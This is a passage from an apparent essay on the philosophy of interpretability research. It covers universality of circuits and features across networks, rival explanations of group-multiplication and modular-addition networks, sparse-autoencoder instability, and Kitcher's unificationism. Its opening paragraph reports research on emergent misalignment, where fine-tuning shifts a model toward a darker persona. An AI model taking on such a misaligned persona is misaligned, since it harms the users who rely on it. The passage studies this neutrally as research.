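*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a testable rival to the simple account. Fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as shift it toward a darker one. The test is to have models play many different people and compare their answers to questionnaires, with harmless fine-tuning as a control. If fine-tuning only selects a character from an intact repertoire, the misaligned models should still play the others as distinctly as before.

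## Do the same patterns recur across models?

The claims about induction heads and personas concern language models in general. An account of networks, like Kitcher's genetics pattern, is more valuable if it covers many cases. If every trained network had its own mechanisms, researchers would need new patterns for each one, and a complete explanation of GPT-2 would not help them understand its successors. Researchers use the term "universality" for the recurrence of the same features or algorithms in separately trained networks.

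*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. On the strong version, similarly trained networks contain the same features and circuits. On the weak version, they follow the same principles but differ in the details. In Kitcher's terms, weak universality means that networks share a pattern, which is all a unificationist needs, and strong universality means that they also fill its blanks in the same way.

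Researchers look for three kinds of likeness, and measure each differently:

- Two networks share a feature if some part of each responds to the same inputs. Researchers run both networks on the same text and correlate the activations. They cannot compare directions as they stand, because the fifth number in one network's activation has nothing to do with the fifth number in another's.
- Two networks share an algorithm if the same steps lead from input to output. No single score measures this, so researchers have to work out how each network computes its answers and test the result by ablation or proof.
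- Two networks share a geometry if they arrange inputs alike. For each input, researchers can list its ten nearest neighbors in each network and count how many names are on both lists. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbors by chance.

Networks that encode the same information may not use it in the same way. For example, two networks that sort sentences by language could both encode spacing and letter patterns, while one relies on spacing and the other on letter patterns.

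### Networks that combine shuffles

The disputes are clearest in small networks that learn group multiplication. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The shuffles of five cards form a group with 120 members. Given any of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order. It usually has one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on one shuffle to a number that depends on the other, then applies ReLU.

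Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks by representation theory, in which mathematicians study groups by means of matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The simplest one assigns +1 to shuffles made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The "standard" one assigns a 4-by-4 matrix to each shuffle of five cards. On this account, the network works in three steps:

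1. It turns each input shuffle into its matrix.
2. Its neurons multiply the two matrices.
3. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and adds up the diagonal.

For the standard representation, the diagonal adds up to the number of cards that return to their starting places, minus 1. The right answer returns all five cards, so it scores 4, the maximum. A candidate that misplaces two cards scores 2.

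In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the scores predicted from the standard and sign representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled only the standard representation, 7 only the sign representation, and 2 were never active. Removing the directions that encode the standard representation's matrix for the combined shuffle raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

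Chughtai and colleagues found signs of the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures. But networks learned different representations from run to run, even with the same data and architecture. Across 50 networks trained on five-card shuffles, most learned the sign and standard representations, some learned others, and the number of representations learned also varied. They took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

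### The same networks, explained by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign. They explained the neurons using cosets. A coset here is a set of shuffles, such as all those that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

In one of their examples, a neuron checks whether the combined shuffle belongs to that set. The first shuffle moves the card from position 5 to some position a, and the second fills position 1 from some position b, so the card reaches position 1 only if a and b are the same. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5 and subtracts a's number from b's. The result is zero exactly when a and b match. ReLU discards negative results, so the network needs another neuron with the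 signs reversed. Neurons for all 25 combinations of a starting and a final position are enough to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the neurons fitted the cosets of some subgroup at least partly, and most fitted almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Swapping the numbers for the two inputs lowered accuracy to 1%. Reversing the signs of one set lowered it to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. The loss fell when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could replace two, a result the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

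*Evaluating Explanations* uses this dispute to show why interpretability needs criteria for choosing between theories, since the two accounts contradict each other but both appeared valid. The networks' outputs could not settle the dispute, because counting the cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer gives scores that correlate with those from the matrices. Both scores depend on how many cards the candidate puts in the right place.

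### What the two accounts left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that was missing from both accounts. In the standard representation, five evenly spaced arrows stand for the five card positions, and the matrix of a shuffle moves the arrows as the shuffle moves the cards. Measuring the five arrows along one direction gives five numbers, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. The neurons come in groups that cover all 25 combinations, and every neuron in a group uses the same five numbers.

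The shared numbers are what make the algorithm work. Call them $v_1,\dots,v_5$. For five cards, the formula that Wu and colleagues give reduces to a penalty on each candidate answer, up to a constant:

$$\text{penalty}=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{n(j)}-v_{p(j)}\big)$$

Here $p(j)$ is the position of card $j$ after the first shuffle, and $n(j)$ is the position it would need for the second shuffle to produce the candidate. For the right answer the two positions agree for every card, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer some positions differ, but the five differences still add up to zero because both lists contain every position once. So if the five numbers are all different, at least one difference is positive, and the candidate receives a penalty.

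When the neurons in a group share the same numbers, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so checking an idealized network on one input checks it on all 14,400. If the neurons used different numbers, the differences would no longer have to cancel, and a wrong answer could go unpenalized on some inputs.

Wu and colleagues used this for compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy. They built an idealized version of each of 100 trained networks and bounded how far the real network could depart from it.

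| Basis of the proof | Networks | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100 | 100% |
| Cosets | 100 | 0% |
| Arrows with shared numbers | 100 | 50.4% |
| Arrows, leaving out networks with a known deviation | 55 | 91.7% |

The average of 50.4% is misleading, because the guarantee was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. It was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and computing it took about a third as long as running every input. Many failures had a visible cause. Some networks did not use the same numbers throughout a group, and others lacked neurons for some of the combinations.

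The 0% result for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the account leaves open, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions may be too harsh. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit and got results in the same direction, so the interventions could not have distinguished between the accounts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in tiny logic networks, where several incompatible algorithms passed a strict test of matching interventions.

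All 100 networks had the neuron-level properties that the two earlier papers described, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand the full algorithm in only about half of them. Their account is still a good example of unification, because a neuron's numbers come from a set of arrows exactly when they fit both the matrix description and the coset description. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one of the same size. The arrows for the standard representation require 25 neurons, while those for the other require 100.

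He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, have since proved that some of these patterns arise for every finite group. In an idealized version of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation, and its weights take the same one-direction form as in the arrow account. The theorem covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and that train on every pair. They did not prove that neurons form complete groups with shared numbers.

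### Clocks and pizzas

Addition that wraps around is also a group, and its matrices are rotations. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues described two ways in which networks carry it out. Both place the numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle, at angles $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$. A "clock" network adds the angles, which gives a point on the circle for $a+b$. A "pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two points, as the networks of Yip and colleagues do:

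$$\tfrac12\big(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b\big)=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big)$$

The same identity holds for the sines, so the midpoint lies along the line at half the summed angle. Zhong and colleagues associated the clock algorithm with networks that learn where to attend and the pizza algorithm with networks whose attention is fixed and uniform. Finding two algorithms for the same small task seemed to refute universality.

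Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock ever occurs in practice. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, the number of times a neuron's response repeats around the circle, and examined each group as a whole. In the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed a filled disc of midpoints, as in a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained at least 703 networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The results for the two kinds of attention were almost identical.

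A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors, forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Since the disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. This claim is loose, because one projection of the torus keeps $a$ and discards $b$, and no network could add using that projection. Their evidence that the two kinds of attention produce the same geometry is strong, but the claim that the torus belongs to the same pattern needs a rule about which projections count.

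McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, unify the accounts at the level of the algorithm. They liken it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each neuron responds to a band of answers that are neighbors when the answers are arranged around a circle in steps set by the neuron's frequency. Each frequency arranges the answers differently, and only the right answer lies in the active band for every frequency.

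This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For addition modulo 59, its theorem implies that with four randomly chosen frequencies, the correct answer's score has at least a 50% chance of exceeding every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. For addition modulo 590, six frequencies are enough. In several kinds of trained networks, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves also left accuracy intact in most settings.

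The bands are weaker evidence, because any neuron that follows a single wave is positive on some band, so finding the bands adds nothing to finding the waves. The account does rule out networks whose neurons don't follow waves, or that need many more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks learn cosets or approximate cosets in every group. For shuffles they rely on Stander and colleagues, whose account gave no guarantee in the proofs of Wu and colleagues. In deeper networks with attention, McCracken and colleagues found neurons after the first layer that track $a+b$ directly, as a clock would, so the answer to the original dispute depends partly on which layer one compares.

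### One algorithm, many circuits

Networks can implement the same algorithm with different parts. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add using many learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into changes to the weights. Every rule that led a network to generalize produced the same wave-based algorithm. With the usual rule, the strength of the outgoing weights was effectively spread across 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons. Evening out the size of the error signal that each neuron received raised this figure to 254.

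Networks with spread-out circuits tolerated neuron deletion better. Networks with concentrated circuits could lose more neurons to deliberate pruning and learned subtraction about twice as fast. Someone who knew only the shared algorithm could predict every sum but might wrongly predict the effects of deleting neurons.

Both the recurrence and the variation have fairly good explanations in these small tasks: the task limits which patterns a network can learn, and the random starting weights determine which of those it learns. According to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network that has learned that the order and grouping of additions make no difference must arrange its numbers along a closed helix, which accounts for the circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the particular frequencies to the starting weights.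 He et al. show that in groups where order doesn't matter, whichever representation is strongest in a neuron at the start suppresses the others exponentially fast.

### Neurons and features in language models

Nobody can list the possible features of English as mathematicians list the representations of a group, so researchers who study language models start by looking for features that match across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. It correlated every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently responded to the same inputs. These neurons were usually interpretable and fell into a few families, such as neurons that switched off attention heads and neurons that changed how uncertain the next prediction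 was.

Models can share many features even if few of their neurons match. If two models had the same features in the same arrangement, but one arrangement were rotated relative to the other, hardly any individual neurons would match. The figure of 1% to 5% is therefore better read as a lower bound on the share of features the models have in common.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons during training. Their share rose from under 5% after 100,000 steps to nearly 6% after 300,000, and most neurons that had become universal stayed so, especially in later layers. Ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions considerably, while ablating all the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe if it means that a model can lose some 94% of its neurons with little harm, and it needs replication with equally large groups of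 neurons.

SAE features should be better units of comparison than neurons, but they add a source of noise. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). A poor match between SAEs from two different models may therefore reflect differences between the SAEs rather than between the models. To interpret a match rate between models, researchers need the match rate between two SAEs of one model as a baseline.

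*SharedSAE* (2026) avoids the matching step by training a single dictionary on several models at once. Each entry can then have a direction in every model, and an entry with a clear direction in two models is a candidate for a shared feature. But this training can also favor merging features that the models use for different purposes. If the features are active on the same tokens, one shared entry takes half as many bits to encode as two separate ones, so merging them reduces the description length.

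The broadest claim is that networks' whole representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even when some train on images and others on text. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "Platonic representation hypothesis". Similarity scores support it only if they exceed what chance would produce. Some scores rise when activations have many dimensions and researchers compare few inputs, so larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Researchers can estimate the chance level by shuffling one model's inputs, so that they no longer match the other's, and recomputing the score.

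Another objection is that models with similar representations need not reason in similar ways. This is the theme of *Convergence without understanding*, which *SharedSAE* cites. For example, all 100 shuffle networks had neurons of the same kind, but not all of them combined those neurons in the way that makes the proof work.

### From recurrence to explanation

In Myrvold's coin example, two matching reports of ten tosses are strong evidence of a common origin. Matching features in two models are similar evidence, but the common origin may be the training text. Models trained on overlapping internet text all encounter French, code and legal prose, so they can all be expected to encode these. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks suggest that even two networks that have learned nothing could "share" a feature for the token "le".

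A feature that recurs because models share training data can still help explain their behavior. If French text leads every model to develop a French feature, and every model uses it to choose French words, then the feature explains the word choice and the data explain why the feature recurs. Shared data matter more for claims about networks in general, such as the claim that any capable model must represent the world in a certain way. Researchers could test such claims on models trained on non-overlapping text, or on text with a topic removed.

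Recurrence is least informative when the shared feature has no effect on behavior. If ten models each had the inert direction that is active on all French text, the single pattern "If the text is French, the direction is active" would cover all ten. By Kitcher's criteria, the pattern would gain conclusions without losing stringency. But every conclusion would be about activations rather than behavior, no matter how many models had the direction.

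Ablating the matched feature in each model would show whether all of them use it, but not whether they use it in the same way. To test that, researchers could transplant the feature's value from one model into another. They would first fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using ordinary text without any French. They would then run the second model on an English sentence and insert the mapped value that the first model's French feature takes on the French translation. If the two features play the same role, the second model should continue in French, much as it does when researchers insert its own French value. The effect should also be much larger than that of a random direction of the same size, or of a feature that matches equally well but that the second model does not use.

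The shuffle networks allow a stricter test. If the account of Wu and colleagues is right, researchers can take the five numbers from one network and put them into all 25 neurons of a group in another without making that group's computation less accurate. Any five different numbers should work as well, so success would show that the two networks share an algorithm, but not that they share its details. The account also predicts that if researchers change the numbers in only some of the neurons, the network should stop penalizing some wrong answers.

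## Is there a single best summary?

Researchers can compare the algorithms of two networks only if they can tell which algorithm each one uses. Kitcher's theory has a similar requirement for science as a whole. A derivation explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the explanatory store, the set of derivations that best unifies the beliefs people accept. In 1989, Kitcher assumed that each body of beliefs has only one such store.

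### Winner takes all

James Woodward, in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Scientific Explanation*, objects that on this view only the most unified known theory explains anything. Newton's mechanics unifies more than Galileo's law of falling bodies, and general relativity unifies more than Newton's mechanics, so neither Galileo's law nor Newton's mechanics would explain why a stone falls as it does. It is more natural to think that all three explain it, and that the later ones do so better. Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, hold that a shallow explanation, such as that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal, is still an explanation.

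Kitcher can't just reply that explanation comes in degrees. He excluded the magician's spell because a store that uses it is less unified than one that uses only chemistry. If a less unified store were merely less explanatory, the spell would still explain a little about why the salt dissolved. Woodward wants a theory with both a threshold, below which a derivation explains nothing, and a scale above it, and argues that Kitcher can have only one of these. Redundancy doesn't distinguish derivations that explain nothing from those that explain a little either. Adding the shadow pattern to the store adds a pattern but no new conclusions, and so does adding Galileo's law to a store that already contains Newton's laws.

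Kitcher's 1989 paper supplies material for a better reply. Chemists once explained why water always contains hydrogen and oxygen in a weight ratio of 1 to 8 by citing its formula, H₂O, and the atomic weights 1 and 16. Later they derived the formula from valences, the numbers of bonds that atoms form, and then derived the valences from electron shells. The old derivation forms the last few lines of the new one, and Kitcher calls this kind of addition explanation extension. He also allows people to answer a question with only part of a derivation in the store. If the question is why a sample of hexed salt dissolved, "it was placed in water" is part of the chemists' derivation and "it was hexed" is not. Belonging to a derivation in the store is therefore a threshold, and answers that meet it can be more or less complete.

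Galileo's law is not strictly true, so it needs one more step. Kitcher holds that scientists explain real events by deriving what would happen in a simplified world and then estimating how far the real world departs from it. Galileo's law would be exact if gravity were the same at every height. Newton's theory implies that gravity 100 meters up is only about 0.003% weaker than on the ground, so the derivation still explains the fall of a stone.

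These replies justify keeping a less unified account if the most unified one contains it as a part or as an ideal case. They don't help when two accounts cover the same facts and neither contains the other. Such accounts can also be equally unified. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an example from Barnes, in which deriving the planets' positions forward in time is as unified as deriving them backward.

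### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the tests that interpretability researchers use can likewise determine a unique explanation of a network's behavior. They looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation has to state which logic gates the network uses along the way and which neurons compute them. Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies:

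- They listed every circuit in the network and kept those that still computed XOR with everything else removed. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each neuron in the circuit. 85 circuits passed, with an average of 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.
- They started from an algorithm, matched its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and checked that interventions on both had the same effect. They tried only two of the 56 candidate algorithms. Both passed, with 159 different matchings between them.

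One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation equals the number of its two inputs that are 1, so it is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only 2 as "true", it is an AND gate. Both interpretations fit perfectly, and a single description with three values would replace them. Some of the 45,543 explanations may therefore conflict only because the study limited variables to true or false. The 85 circuits are harder to reconcile because they differ in which neurons and connections perform the computation.

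When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

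The first strategy removes everything outside the circuit. By this weak test, six subcomponents looked sufficient for predicting "her" after "The princess lost". Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, which would probably eliminate many candidates. They doubt that simplicity can decide among the rest. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and they see no good reason to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

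One option is to give up the demand for a single explanation, since an account that predicts and controls a network may be good enough. Physicists accept two formulations of mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Results from tiny logic networks are weak evidence about language models, but anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in larger networks has to show why it would.

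### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Researchers cannot list every explanation of a language model, but they can train the same kind of SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

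This test produced the 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 entries. Two SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained on a model with 160 million weights, shared 42% of their entries. Even with nine such SAEs, about 35% of the entries in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and dictionaries trained for longer overlapped more. SAEs that penalize total strength overlapped more than SAEs that keep the K largest entries, and earlier researchers had found over 90% overlap in smaller dictionaries trained with the strength penalty.

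Some of the unshared entries were meaningful. One SAE had a clear entry for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the entry paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Dictionaries also change with their width, as feature splitting shows. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leask and colleagues (2025) could merge entries across dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that SAE entries are not canonical units of analysis. If a small dictionary has one entry for base64 text and a large one has several, neither dictionary obviously contains the real units.

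Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the seed affects what the SAE does. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with an average rate of about 75%. The unstable entries were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable entries did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a common core of features, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features. Massive activations are another source of entries that fail to reappear.

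### What might stay fixed

Dorrell derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the standard training objective, which give some idea of when a dictionary should be stable. A set of entries passes if, whenever one entry is off, the others still span their full range of values. "French" and "wine" pass if texts that aren't French include both texts with no mention of wine and texts entirely about it. Two entries that are never off together can fail if their directions are similar, because mixing them can then lower the training loss. When Dorrell checked real SAEs, they met the conditions on the data used to train them but increasingly failed on data less like it. A dictionary can therefore be the best one for some texts without being the best one for the network.

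The stable unit may sometimes be a subspace, such as a plane, rather than a single direction. Language models arrange the months in a ring, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that a method using single directions must split such a feature across several of them. If only one direction may be active at a time, staying within 10% of every point on a circle takes 16 directions, and staying within 5% takes 32. If two may be active, two directions reproduce the circle exactly, but a penalty on total activation strength still favors adding more.

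Dalili and Mahdavi instead trained groups of directions that switch on together, much like the blocks of Fel and colleagues. In the language model Mistral-7B, one group captured the whole ring of months, in calendar order. In GPT-2, their method was less likely than an ordinary SAE to leave a general entry off when a more specific one applied, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

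Two SAEs can learn different directions that span the same plane, because a plane has no preferred axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in the unstable entries, which spanned nearly the same subspace from seed to seed. But that subspace covered roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so in a 768-dimensional layer, SAEs could still learn different directions within a space of over 450 dimensions.

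The most ambitious proposal is that single directions are the right units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ fixed directions, called atoms, and that the inputs include every combination of $K$ atoms at widely varying strengths. They prove that the dictionary of atoms is then unique in the sense that no other exact dictionary can use fewer entries per input, and any exact dictionary with fewer entries in total needs at least $2K$ of them for some input.

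One of their examples shows why. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need "nosidewalk". That makes two words to learn, the same as "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing the lone tree takes both of them instead of one.

The theory also predicts that dictionaries that are too small should contain the most common atoms, and that larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions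 of greatest variation. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew, as in feature splitting, and then returned at larger sizes, as the theory had predicted.

Dorrell's proof that optimal dictionaries lose general entries does not contradict this, because Dorrell's objective penalizes the total strength of active entries, while Peng and colleagues limit their number. The returning features are the best evidence for atoms so far, since the usual account of splitting does not predict them. But entries could also match because they reflect concepts that are common in text, so the results do not yet show that a model computes with its atoms.

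### Shortest in which language?

We might hope to choose between rival accounts by their length. There are two natural ways to compute XOR from simpler gates, and the table shows how many gates each takes in two languages. The first language has AND, OR and NOT, while the second has only OR and a gate for "X and not Y", so AND takes two gates.

| Algorithm | Gates with AND, OR, NOT | Gates with OR, "and not" |
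|---|---|---|
| (A or B) and not (A and B) | 4 | 4 |
| (A and not B) or (B and not A) | 5 | 3 |

The first algorithm is shorter in one language, and the second is shorter in the other.

A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$,

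$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

where $c$ depends on the languages but not on $x$. The proof is short. Anyone can turn a program in $V$ into a program in $U$ by putting an interpreter for $V$ in front of it, which adds the same number of bits whatever the data. This is called the invariance theorem.

The theorem helps when the difference between two accounts is large. If the interpreters take 10,000 bits each, no change of language can reverse a difference of more than 20,000 bits. But the gap between the two XOR algorithms is far smaller than 10,000 bits, and so is the 250-bit gap between the spacing rule and the letter rule for the network that sorts sentences by language. The theorem also compares only the lengths of the shortest programs in each language, and those programs may describe the data in entirely different ways.

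The invariance theorem does not cover SAEs, because an SAE's format is not a general-purpose language. A list of single directions cannot define a block and then reuse it, so the gap in length between its descriptions and those in a format with reusable blocks can grow with every token. No procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so researchers have to choose a restricted format first.

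### Several right summaries

A pluralist would stop looking for a single best summary. A city map and a road atlas can both be accurate, and so can a small dictionary with an entry for base64 and a large one with entries for its digits and letters. Potochnik's *A Neurathian Conception of the Unity of Science* develops an old idea that science is unified when its fields coordinate, with none of them privileged. Kitcher also defended a form of pluralism in a reply to the philosopher Helen Longino. He held that there are many systems of representation and that the ideal of a complete account of nature is incoherent, but that the representations that fit nature are consistent with one another.

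This condition limits pluralism. Accounts at different levels of detail usually meet it, but two accounts that attribute XOR to different neurons don't, unless each claims only that its neurons would be enough on their own. Méloux and colleagues chose rival accounts with the same aim and level of detail, so the pluralist cannot attribute the disagreement to different purposes.

Pluralism creates problems for a unificationist. By Kitcher's criteria, keeping three dictionaries for one layer adds many patterns and few conclusions. It also weakens his answer about the hexed salt, which relied on a single comparison in which chemistry comes out best. If each level of detail has its own comparison, someone has to decide which levels count, and Kitcher's criteria only rank the candidates within a level.

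The larger problem is for Kitcher's view of causation, which holds that an event's causes are among the factors that science would cite in its most unified account, in the long run. If several accounts are equally good and cite different factors, then either what causes what depends on the account, or something other than unification settles it. The causal view does not have this problem. Ablating the base64 entry in a small dictionary and ablating its parts in a large one are two experiments on the same network, and both results can be true.
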